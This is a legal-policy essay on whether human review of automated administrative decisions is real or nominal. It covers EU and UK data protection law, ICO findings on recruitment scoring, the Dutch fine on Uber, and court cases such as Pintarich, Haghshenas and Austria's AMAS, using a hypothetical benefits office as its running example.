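# Human reviewers without defined duties in automated administrative decisions

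## What a human reviewer is, and what the law leaves unsaid

In public administration, a human reviewer is an official who looks at a computer system's output before a decision is made about a person, or who looks at the decision again afterwards. The official might be a benefits officer, a tax inspector or a visa clerk. The system might use hand-written rules (refuse if savings exceed the limit) or a model trained on past cases. Both count as automated systems because they produce a score, a classification, a recommendation or an outcome about a person.

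In the United States, over forty government policies require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions, according to a count by the researcher Ben Green cited in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). The three law professors define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision. They consider this definition problematic but use it because most regulators think in those terms. The definition leaves out the people who designed the software, bought it or set the daily workload. It also doesn't specify the person's purpose, which could be correcting errors or just slowing the process down.

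A decision is solely automated if no human takes part in it, or if the law does not count the human's part as meaningful. In an assisted decision, a human formally decides after seeing the system's output. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, illustrate the difference with two online loan applications. In the assisted case, a person decides whether to lend, using a profile that software produced. In the solely automated case, an algorithm decides, and the applicant gets the answer without "any prior and meaningful assessment by a human". Many decisions fall between the two because an official signs them but adopts the system's output without considering it. This is called nominal review, or rubber-stamping, and much of the legal difficulty lies in determining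 whether the resulting decision is assisted or solely automated.

A reviewer who acts before a decision takes effect can stop a mistake when the person has suffered little more than a delay, while one who acts afterwards is reviewing a decision that already binds someone, often only because that person complained. Section 50C of the United Kingdom's *Data Protection Act 2018* provides an unusual example of later review. It allows police and other law-enforcement bodies to omit the normal safeguards for a solely automated decision, including telling the person about it, where those safeguards would, for example, prejudice a criminal investigation. A body that does this must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

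### An invented benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, software reads each claim and recommends granting or refusing it. The recommendation is wrong in 5% of cases. An officer confirms or changes it, and the authority then sends a letter in its own name. The officer handles 120 claims in a seven-hour day, which allows 3.5 minutes per claim if the officer takes no breaks or phone calls. No rule specifies what the officer must read, check or record.

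On an average day, six of the 120 recommendations are wrong, and nothing distinguishes them from the other 114. The officer has an average of 3.5 minutes per file and could spend twenty on a difficult one, but the extra time would use up the full allowance of nearly five other claimants. Some of the six errors are refusals of people who qualify, and the others are grants to people who do not qualify and have little reason to complain.

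The override rate is the share of recommendations that the officer changes, and the catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer corrects. An officer who changes six recommendations a day has an override rate of 5%. Even though this matches the software's error rate, the catch rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on how many of those six recommendations were wrong. If all six were correct, the officer's changes leave claimants with twelve wrong decisions that day instead of six.

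An officer who clicks "confirm" 120 times without opening a file will be right 114 times. In this setting, psychologists and lawyers worry about automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves and to check it less. Relying on software that is usually right is sensible up to a point. It becomes a bias when the officer trusts the software more than the evidence in the file justifies, for instance when a clearly visible payslip contradicts the recommendation and the officer passes over it.

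### Where the rules stop

The simplest reason an office like this can run without any rule for the officer is that the governing statute never mentions the software. A benefits act sets out who qualifies and gives an officer the power to decide. If Parliament passed it before anyone thought of automated recommendations, it has no rule on how much weight the officer may give a recommendation, or whether the officer may rely on the recommendation alone. The authority can install the system without any amendment to the act.

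France has addressed part of this problem by requiring a notice when an algorithm played a part in a decision. According to data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite*, a French government guide, this requirement also covers decisions that are not fully automated, even if the algorithm is an Excel workbook or a scoring grid on paper. Since July 2020, a missing notice has made a decision void, but only if the decision was fully automated. The claimant learns from the notice that an algorithm was involved, but not what the officer did with its output.

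A law that addresses automation can also leave the reviewer's duties undefined if it restricts only decisions based "solely" on it. An authority can avoid the restriction by adding a person whose involvement counts, and any guidance the restriction might have given about that person's work then no longer applies. The least demanding test of involvement applies to the UK's intelligence services. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats their decisions as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so the opportunity is enough even if nobody takes it.

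A legislature can go further and require human oversight, yet list no duties for the overseer. Suppose a new rule in the invented office reads: "An officer shall oversee all recommendations." The officer still has 3.5 minutes per claim, and still has to guess whether overseeing means reading the file, reading the recommendation or monitoring the day's totals. Crootof and colleagues complain that regulators often deploy humans "sloppily", in ways that set up both the person and the larger system to fail. Any help from the oversight requirements in the EU's AI Act will not come soon. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the Act's obligations for one large group of high-risk systems, including hiring and credit-scoring software, from August 2026 to December 2027.

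### The word "solely", from 1978 to 2026

The restriction on "solely" automated decisions goes back to France's data protection law of January 1978, whose final text is the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). Article 2 covers decisions that involve assessing human behaviour. A court may not base such a decision at all on automated processing that profiles someone's personality. An administrative body or a private company may not use that processing as the *seul fondement*, the sole basis, so it may rely on a profile as long as something else also counts. The article does not specify what else must count, or how much. Article 3 adds a right for people to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

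Few countries copied the French rule until the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive spread it. Article 15 required member states to give every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing of data". The right applied only if the decision had legal or other significant effects and the processing evaluated personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, an early legal analysis of the article, found two worries in the European Commission's explanations of its drafts. One was that people would lose their say in decisions that institutions based on their "data shadow". The other was that computer results look objective, so "a human decision-maker may attach too much weight" to them and abdicate responsibility.

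That second worry is about automation bias, though the Commission did not use the term. Read strictly, a rule about "solely" automated decisions would not cover the case the Commission described, because a person who gives the machine too much weight is still part of the process. Bygrave noted that a very strict reading would leave the article with no practical effect, since humans write all the programs and no decision would ever be wholly automatic. He proposed a relative reading, under which a decision is solely automated when a person "fails to actively exercise any real influence" on the outcome, even if the paperwork names that person as the decision-maker. He also expected the article to matter more for companies than for public bodies, at least in countries where administrative law already gave broad rights of appeal.

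The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the word "solely". Its Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article is broader than the directive because it no longer requires the processing to evaluate personal aspects. In its guidance, the Working Party treats a speeding fine issued purely on camera evidence as an automated decision, even though nobody has profiled the driver. It also gives the denial of child or housing benefit as an example of a legal effect, so the article could cover the invented office's decisions. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and, most usefully for a public authority, for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable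 safeguards.

The final version of the guidance, from February 2018, went beyond the text of the law on two points. First, it interpreted Article 22 as a general prohibition that protects people whether or not they invoke it. Second, under the guidance, the "controller" (the body responsible for the data processing, here the benefits authority) cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

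This guidance is the closest EU data protection law comes to a job description for the officer, but it is advice on how to read the regulation and lacks the regulation's legal force. It is also thin, with no minimum for time or reading. The officer in the example has the authority to change a recommendation, and presumably the competence, but whether anyone can consider all the relevant data in 3.5 minutes depends on what is relevant. Under the guidance, the controller should record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in the data protection impact assessment, which covers the whole process. The passage on human involvement does not call for a note in each claimant's file.

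The UK inherited Article 22 but has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, as set out in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act thus adopts the word "meaningful" from the 2018 guidance, but does not define it. It requires only that anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that human involvement is or is not meaningful in whole classes of case. A minister could therefore, in principle, decide by regulation whether the officer's 3.5 minutes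 count as meaningful involvement.

Whether a decision counts as solely automated now matters less in the UK than in the EU. British authorities may fully automate significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C, such as a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive categories of data, including health, so the distinction would still matter a good deal to an office that handles disability claims.

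The European Commission wanted to loosen the EU rule too. AK Europa (2026), which opposes the change, described the Commission's reform package as a move away from the general ban. In March, the digital rights network EDRi noted in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the member states' first compromise draft had dropped the change to Article 22. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that the European Parliament should have its own in February 2027. The 2016 wording stands until the two sides reach a deal.

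### When the decision is wrong

Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing a woman's claim, the officer confirms, and she loses her flat before anyone notices. She can ask a court for judicial review, which examines whether a public body made its decision lawfully. The exact grounds vary between countries, but the court generally checks whether the authority had the power to decide, followed a fair procedure, considered everything it had to and stayed within the bounds of reason. It does not normally decide whether she deserved the benefit, so it can uphold a mistaken refusal or overturn a correct one. A claimant who wins often gets only a fresh decision by the same authority. Several of the court's tests concern how somebody reached the decision, so what the officer did in the unrecorded minutes before confirming matters to the court.

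She may also want to know who was at fault. The officer can reply that no rule required opening the file. The manager who set the workload at 120 claims broke no rule about time, because there is none. The supplier promised software that is right 95% of the time and delivered it. The legislature gave the decision to an officer, and an officer made it. This is an accountability gap, meaning that a decision has harmed someone but nobody can show that any particular person failed in a duty concerning it.

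The woman still has a remedy despite this gap. The authority can reverse the refusal and pay the arrears, and in many legal systems the authority itself is responsible for what its staff do. But no one can tell her who should have caught the mistake. A new rule requiring the officer to read every file would not be enough to change that unless the officer also had to record having done so. Without a record, she would have to prove that the officer did not read her file during a particular 3.5 minutes one afternoon.

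## Why regulators struggle to tell real review from nominal review

A regulator that receives a complaint about the invented benefits office must first establish whether the rules on automated decisions apply. In the UK, the main protection is Article 22C, which requires the authority to tell the claimant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI did much to shape the outcome. If the officer's 3.5 minutes count as meaningful involvement, the claimant has no rights under Article 22C.

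### How adding a person takes a process outside the rules

The authority itself judges whether its decisions are solely automated, and usually nobody outside checks that judgment in advance. If it concludes that they are not, because an officer confirms each recommendation, it does not owe claimants the safeguards for solely automated decisions and has no reason to tell them that software may in effect have decided their case. Claimants then have little cause to suspect that the officer's review was nominal, so they don't complain about it, and the regulator loses one of its usual ways of learning about problems. A regulator that investigates without a complaint has to reconstruct how the officer worked.

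An authority can use human review to avoid Article 22C without acting in bad faith. In *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on recruitment, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts that employers can either build real human involvement into the process or automate fully and apply the safeguards that Article 22C requires. If an authority provides careful review to avoid those safeguards, its claimants still benefit from that review.

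Real review costs much more than nominal review. In the invented office, spending twenty minutes on each of the day's 120 claims would take 40 hours, or nearly six officers. Spending ten seconds on each would take one officer twenty minutes. Both arrangements place a human between the recommendation and the letter, and they look much the same on an organisation chart, so an authority that is short of money has a reason to adopt nominal review and describe it as real review.

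Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, see the same incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, so organisations had a reason to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without specifying what the human did. The researchers compare this practice to greenwashing and think the word "solely" in the GDPR has a similar effect. Their argument is about language, though, and they do not count how many organisations do this.

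### Why self-reports settle little

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from March, reports that 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. Among large firms, the figure was 10%. The ICO defines automated decision-making as decisions without meaningful human involvement. It says many organisations instead classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". From this it infers that solely automated decisions really are uncommon, because "many systems retain a level of human involvement".

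That inference assumes the labels are accurate. "A level of human involvement" is also a lower standard than the one in Article 22A, and an officer who confirms 120 recommendations without reading them would meet that lower standard.

Other figures in the assessment depend heavily on how automated decision-making is defined. It cites Bank of England data in which 55% of AI applications in UK finance involved automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. Under the ICO's definition, nearly all of the other 53% would have to be systems with nominal review. It is far more likely that the Bank used a broader definition.

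For central government, the assessment points to a public register where departments and arm's-length bodies have to publish details of any algorithmic tool with a significant influence on decisions that affect the public. By November 2025 it listed more than 100 systems, including ones for Universal Credit risk scoring, child maintenance compliance and the selection of tax cases for investigation. A tool can have a significant influence whether or not an official reads its output carefully, so readers cannot tell from the register whether decisions made with it are assisted or solely automated.

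The assessment also reports a government survey of AI adopters, in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. The survey covered AI adopters in general, some of which may make no automated decisions about people. The percentages are also shares of organisations, which may differ greatly from shares of decisions. A firm that looks at one output in fifty can truthfully report that it checks its outputs. The invented benefits office could report significant checking in good faith because an officer confirms every recommendation, even though whoever filled in the form would not know how many files anyone had opened.

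Survey answers also depend on the question. The ICO's recruitment report cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc asked different people about a narrower matter, so its result does not contradict the government's 2%, but a regulator who had seen only the government's figure would hardly have expected Zinc's.

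### The recruitment inquiry

The ICO's inquiry into recruitment went further than a survey because its staff could compare employers' claims with evidence of what they did. For *Recruitment rewired*, over 30 employers talked voluntarily to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers tended to use automated tools early, before anyone had met the candidate. The software scored written applications, psychometric tests, behavioural games or recorded interviews. It often produced a "fit" score based on weights the recruiter had chosen for qualities such as adaptability.

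Most of the employers regarded the scoring tools as decision support. They told the ICO that they required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. But the ICO concluded from the evidence that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO also frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

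The volume of applications explains much of this. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. It has to reject 99% of applicants, and its recruiters' job is to find the other 1%. Reading a low-scoring applicant's answers takes time and rarely helps to fill a post. The ICO found that the tension between efficiency and real involvement was most noticeable when candidates were rejected, which is also when a mistake harms them most.

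An ICO case study describes a manager using software that gives each candidate an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, may read some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated.

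The manager had the same screen, access and authority to overrule the software for red candidates as for green ones. The reviews differed only in whether the manager used them. A regulator who asked only for the training materials and a description of the dashboard would have concluded that every candidate got a proper review.

Specialists often help to design and configure the scoring model, but the ICO does not count this work as involvement in a candidate's rejection, because it happens long before anyone applies and cannot alter a particular outcome. By the same logic, the policy team that sets the weights in a benefits system takes no part in deciding anyone's claim.

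The ICO was more lenient about employers that filtered applicants with yes-or-no questions, for instance on the right to work in the UK. It does not regard the result as a "decision", because the software applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the candidate. If the same reading applied to public administration, a lot of older benefits software would fall outside the rules even with no human reviewer, since refusing everyone whose savings exceed a limit is also a fixed rule. The EU guidance suggests otherwise, because it counts a speeding fine based only on camera evidence as an automated decision. The ICO was writing about job applications, and it may well see a refusal of benefits differently.

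Employers who wrongly believed their decisions were not solely automated had not put the specific safeguards for solely automated decisions in place, and their privacy notices did not properly tell candidates what was happening. Many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision and having a person look at it, which the ICO called a good basis to build on. Some had not completed a data protection impact assessment before they started. Many of the assessments the ICO read, which under the EU guidance should record the human's role, lacked the minimum contents.

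These findings deserve some caution. The ICO says its work was neither an audit nor an investigation, and its central finding is that many employers are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. It did not study outcomes, so the number of candidates wrongly rejected is unknown. The employers also volunteered to take part. Firms with more to hide may have stayed away, which would mean ordinary practice is worse than the report suggests, but this is a guess.

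### One officer, two kinds of decision

A public authority can end up with the same split. Suppose that a benefits office is under pressure to prevent overpayments, and its software recommends 80 grants and 40 refusals one day. The officer spends five minutes checking each proposed grant for signs of fraud, which takes 400 of the day's 420 minutes and leaves 30 seconds for each refusal. On the ICO's reasoning, the 80 grants are assisted decisions, while the 40 refusals may well be solely automated, even though the same officer made them all under the same procedure. If so, the authority would owe the 40 refused claimants the Article 22C safeguards without knowing it, because its own statistics show an average of 3.5 minutes per claim.

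Article 22A supports this case-by-case reading because it refers to human involvement in "the taking of the decision", in the singular. The ICO accordingly expects employers either to apply the safeguards or to ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate. This makes a regulator's work much harder, because it cannot classify the benefits office once for all its decisions. A reviewer may be meaningfully involved in one claimant's decision but not in the next, so a few well-reviewed files prove little about the rest.

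### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions in which it found no human reviewer at all, so it did not have to judge whether a review was real or nominal. According to the European Data Protection Board's online summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were deactivated. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions.

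The case began when a human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) treats the deactivations as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. The rest of the legal analysis was then fairly short, because cutting off someone's earnings clearly affects them significantly and there was no reviewer whose attention, competence or authority anyone had to assess.

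PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the Dutch authority consulted in March 2025 on draft guidance under which human assessors must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. The guidance prepared the authority for harder cases than Uber's. It could fine Uber without applying the draft standard to any actual assessor, so the article goes too far when it describes the fine as converting that work into enforcement. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, quote the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", but the case did not require her to specify how closely.

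If Uber had employed a clerk to approve each deactivation, the authority would have needed to know what the clerk saw, how long the clerk took and how often the clerk refused. Those questions are closer to the ones in the 2023 Amsterdam judgments on the same company. Whether a person was involved at all is a simpler question, but even that is disputed. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber denied ever having automated permanent deactivations. Uber also argued that the fine was disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, Uber's position was slightly different: it no longer deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone.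 Still, a regulator has a fair chance of establishing from staff records and system logs whether a person handled a given case.

According to the EDPB summary dated 8 October 2026, Uber has appealed the finding and there is no final judicial decision yet. The Dutch authority accepts that Uber has stopped the violations, and Uber says its policies now include human review. The fine does not show whether that review is any good. It deters organisations from leaving out human review, which is the easiest breach for regulators to prove and for organisations to appear to fix.

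### What is missing when nobody wrote down a duty

A regulator visiting the benefits office would find an officer at the desk but would have no rule for judging whether the officer's review was inadequate. The phrase "meaningful human involvement" is used to classify a decision after it is made, and doesn't tell the officer how to review a claim. An officer who confirms a refusal after 30 seconds therefore breaks no rule about review. The regulator can argue that 30 seconds was too short to be meaningful, and the authority can reply that the claim was simple. If a rule required the officer to open the claimant's evidence before confirming a refusal, the regulator and the authority could argue about whether the officer had opened it.

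The ICO is trying to narrow the gap with guidance. Under its draft test, human involvement is meaningful, roughly, if the reviewer has real influence over the result. In its impact assessment, the ICO considered a more ambitious package that would have set out degrees of human involvement, specified which count as meaningful, and reviewed technical and organisational measures. It chose a simpler update for now because it thought the package would be hard to deliver, partly because smaller organisations might struggle with the technical recommendations. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

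The regulator also has no particular record to demand. The office's software probably logs that an officer confirmed a refusal at 2.12 p.m., but a careful officer and a careless one can leave the same entry. If no rule requires a note of what the officer read, a missing note is not a breach and is only weak evidence of one. Data protection law requires organisations to be able to demonstrate their compliance, so a regulator can challenge an employer that cannot show how it keeps managers from deferring to the scores. But this general duty lets the organisation choose most of its own evidence. It will tend to offer a written procedure and training slides, but the manager in the red, amber and green case had completed the training. Reading times or override rates might reveal more, though neither is conclusive.

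Finally, the regulator may have no named person to question. It would normally act against the authority, not the officer, so it needs the reviewer mainly as a witness. Only the person who confirmed the refusal can explain what was on the screen and why a payslip in the file seemed not to matter. In an office where several officers share a queue and nobody has a defined duty to check, that person may be hard to identify and may not remember the file. Employers mostly told the ICO what they required of their hiring managers, so to learn what happened to a particular red candidate, the ICO would have had to find and ask the manager who clicked "reject".

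## Why reviewing courts struggle to assess the reviewer's part

Suppose the woman who lost her flat takes the invented benefits office to court. She has a refusal letter in the authority's name and a payslip showing that she qualifies. The authority has the software and the logs, and it employs the officer. She believes the officer confirmed the refusal without opening her file. The court may decide her case without finding out whether that is true, depending on the country and her legal grounds.

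### Whether anyone made a decision

Courts normally need a decision to review, and when an office sends letters by computer, it can be unclear whether there was one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia considered a letter that a tax official had generated but not read.

Joseph Pintarich owed about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including roughly $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an authorised officer in Hobart. Celantano spoke to both men by telephone, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced the letter and sent it from another location. The letter stated, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43", and described this sum as a payout figure that included estimated interest.

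Because of the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid the tax office on time. The office later told him that it had issued the letter by mistake, and it agreed to waive only a very small part of the interest. He argued in court that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again.

In his evidence, Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He said he had never decided to waive anything, because he believed amounts above $75,000 needed a more senior officer's approval. In fact, he had authority to waive the whole sum.

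All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but two of them ruled against him. In their view, a decision to waive interest required both a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. The letter was the outward expression, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a commentary on the case, traces this two-part test to an earlier immigration judgment. The majority conceded that the earlier case had raised a different problem, since nobody there doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the claim.

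The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair. They thought such mix-ups were unlikely to be common, and that an agency wanting to disown a letter would usually need evidence that it did not reflect a real conclusion. They also refused to let Pintarich argue at that late stage that the letter was a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on what it had told him. Those arguments might have helped him if he had raised them at trial.

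Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether Celantano was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, on a request the office had given him. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs without checking. He thought it would upend administrative law if officials could disown such a letter by saying it didn't match what they had thought. He also wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", and doubted that the problem would stay rare as officials and automated systems came to depend on each other more.

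The majority's test sets no minimum standard for how an official reaches a conclusion. In the benefits office, an officer who sees "refuse" on the screen, thinks "fine" and clicks has probably reached a conclusion about that claim. If the officer ticks forty refusals and confirms them all together, it is much less clear that the officer reached a conclusion about any one claimant. Only the officer knows which happened, and the majority's approach lets the officer's own account override the letter.

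A finding that nobody had decided her claim would do the woman little harm. Her claim would still be open and the authority would have to decide it, which is about what she could expect from winning a judicial review. The danger is greater for a claimant who receives a grant and signs a lease because of it. The authority could later tell that claimant, as happened to Pintarich, that it never made a decision.

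Kerr's approach would protect the claimant with the lease, because the grant letter would count as a decision whatever the officer had been thinking. For the same reason, the woman would have a refusal to challenge, but she would then have to show what was wrong with it. Some statutes settle whether a decision exists by treating a computer program's decision as the agency's own. Kerr cited Australia's law on registering business names as an example.

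### What the claimant can prove

Someone who alleges that an official acted unlawfully generally has to prove it. Courts in many countries also apply a presumption of regularity. They assume that an official with the power to act took the steps the law required, until someone produces evidence to the contrary. Without this presumption, the benefits authority might have to prove every routine step in each of the officer's 120 daily decisions, including the many that nobody has reason to doubt.

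The presumption that an officer read the file made good sense when officers worked without recommendations. An officer who had to work out whether a claimant qualified could hardly do so without opening the file, so her decision was some evidence that she had read something in it. Now that software recommends an outcome, she can produce a full day's decisions, nearly all of them correct, without reading a single payslip. A court that still applies the presumption is assuming that she read the file when she no longer needs to do so to reach a decision.

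The presumption can also help a claimant. Pintarich invoked it when the tax office argued that Celantano had never satisfied himself that the legal conditions for waiving interest were met. The majority did not rule on the point because they had already found there was no decision.

The woman needs evidence to rebut the presumption, and in judicial review most of the evidence is the record that the authority supplies. Courts are reluctant to let claimants question officials about their reasoning. In *United States v Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that the parties should never have been allowed to question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. Celantano did give evidence about his thinking, which helped the tax office. The woman has no comparable witness unless the officer volunteers or the court makes an exception.

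*Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a Canadian Federal Court judgment, shows how little a court may need to know about the official's work. According to the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association, a visa officer in Ankara refused a man a work permit because the officer doubted he would go home when his permitted stay ended. The applicant argued that artificial intelligence, in the form of software called Chinook, had really produced the refusal.

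The Canadian immigration department has used Chinook, an Excel-based tool, since 2018, according to Otchengco, a law student. Officers can see many applications on one screen. They can also create "risk indicators" and word flags to pick out applications of concern, according to Meurrens on Immigration, a Canadian legal blog. The department maintains that Chinook uses no AI to make decisions, contains no decision-making algorithm and recommends no outcome, as reported in the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*.

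Justice Brown rejected the applicant's argument. In the passage that BC Injury Law quotes, he relied on evidence that "the Decision was made by a Visa Officer and not by software". He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, which is hard to reconcile with the department's description of Chinook. The discrepancy did not affect the result, because what mattered to him was whether the decision was reasonable in light of the record, with or without AI.

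This has considerable merit. If the officer's reasons ignore a payslip that plainly contradicts them, the woman can win without seeing a log, understanding the software, or proving whether the model or the officer made the mistake. If the court insisted on reconstructing the process first, her case might become slower and more expensive without becoming stronger.

The approach works less well where the law leaves a lot to the official's judgment. Whether a visa applicant will go home on time is a prediction, and on many files an officer could reasonably grant or refuse. The applicant then relies on somebody to weigh his circumstances, and a court's finding that the refusal was reasonable doesn't establish that anybody did. Knowing that an officer made the decision doesn't help much either, because an officer who clicks "confirm" 120 times a day has, in that sense, made 120 decisions.

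The applicants in *Mehrara v Canada* (2024) argued that the official record was incomplete because the department did not keep certain information that Chinook produced during processing. The Federal Court of Canada summarised their argument as being that a court cannot do its job properly without the material the officer viewed. The applicants also argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, meaning that it had improperly restricted the officer's freedom to decide. Otchengco reports that the court held the refusals unreasonable, so the applicants won without seeing the missing material.

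CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making* describes an earlier case with the same gap in the record. The department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets or included them in the court record, and it tried to address the problem with a sworn statement. The judge dismissed the case on other grounds and left the issue undecided.

If the department deletes the working spreadsheet and no rule requires it to be kept, the applicant has no evidence to rebut the presumption that the officer looked properly. The missing record might suggest that the officer did very little, but courts sometimes have to choose between that inference and the ordinary explanation that nobody thought the spreadsheet worth saving.

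### How far the score settled the matter

A court that can see how a reviewer works may still have trouble deciding how much the reviewer contributed. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to make its advisers use a scoring model called AMAS from January 2021. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's supreme administrative court, the model used ten kinds of data, including age, sex, education, health and care duties. It estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and grouped them by high, medium or low prospects. It took no account of motivation, debt, addiction or housing.

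Jobseekers in the low group could use 90 to 95% of the support measures but not the expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. An adviser was to discuss the score with the jobseeker and had the final say over the group. The lawsuit was largely about how much that final say mattered. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), who analysed the dispute before it ended, therefore centred their study on Article 22 of the GDPR.

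The data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020 unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis by the end of the year. It also thought the system made automated decisions. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, but thought that they did not bind the AMS and that nobody could check compliance with them. It could not rule out that some advisers would simply follow the score, and worried that shorter appointments would encourage them to.

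The federal administrative court lifted the ban in December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and it considered the guidelines binding. These told advisers to discuss the score with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide. The court dismissed the worry about short appointments and routine acceptance as outside the case, because it concerned the AMS's success in preventing misuse rather than the lawfulness of the system. Since the guidelines prescribed proper conduct, the court did not examine what advisers would actually do.

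The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this judgment in December 2023, two weeks after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that a score can itself be an automated decision. The Austrian judges asked whether the AMAS score was decisive (*maßgeblich*) in assigning people to groups. The fact that advisers had the final say did not settle this. Even if training and guidelines showed that advisers did not rely on the score alone, it could still have been decisive.

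The Verwaltungsgerichtshof could not decide the point because the lower court had not established what else advisers took into account, how much weight they gave it, or how the AMS intended them to use the score. It therefore sent the case back for a hearing. The answer mattered because the judges saw nothing in the employment service's statute that authorised an automated decision of this kind.

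Whether a recommendation was "decisive" is difficult to measure, even with good data. Suppose the benefits officer agrees with the software on 114 of 120 claims. This doesn't show that the software decides nearly every claim, because the software is right 95% of the time, and an officer who read every file carefully and never made a mistake would agree with it just as often. To learn whether the recommendation was decisive, the court would need to know what the officer would have decided on the same file with a different recommendation, or none.

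On 1 September 2025, the federal administrative court again ruled for the AMS, this time after looking more closely at the arrangements, which PPC Land lists in its account of the ruling. Advisers had to interview each jobseeker before assessing their prospects. They were trained on factors the model missed, and the court described them as "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from a score they disagreed with. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Advisers could see an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible. The AMS also tracked how often advisers made changes, so that it could intervene if someone accepted every score.

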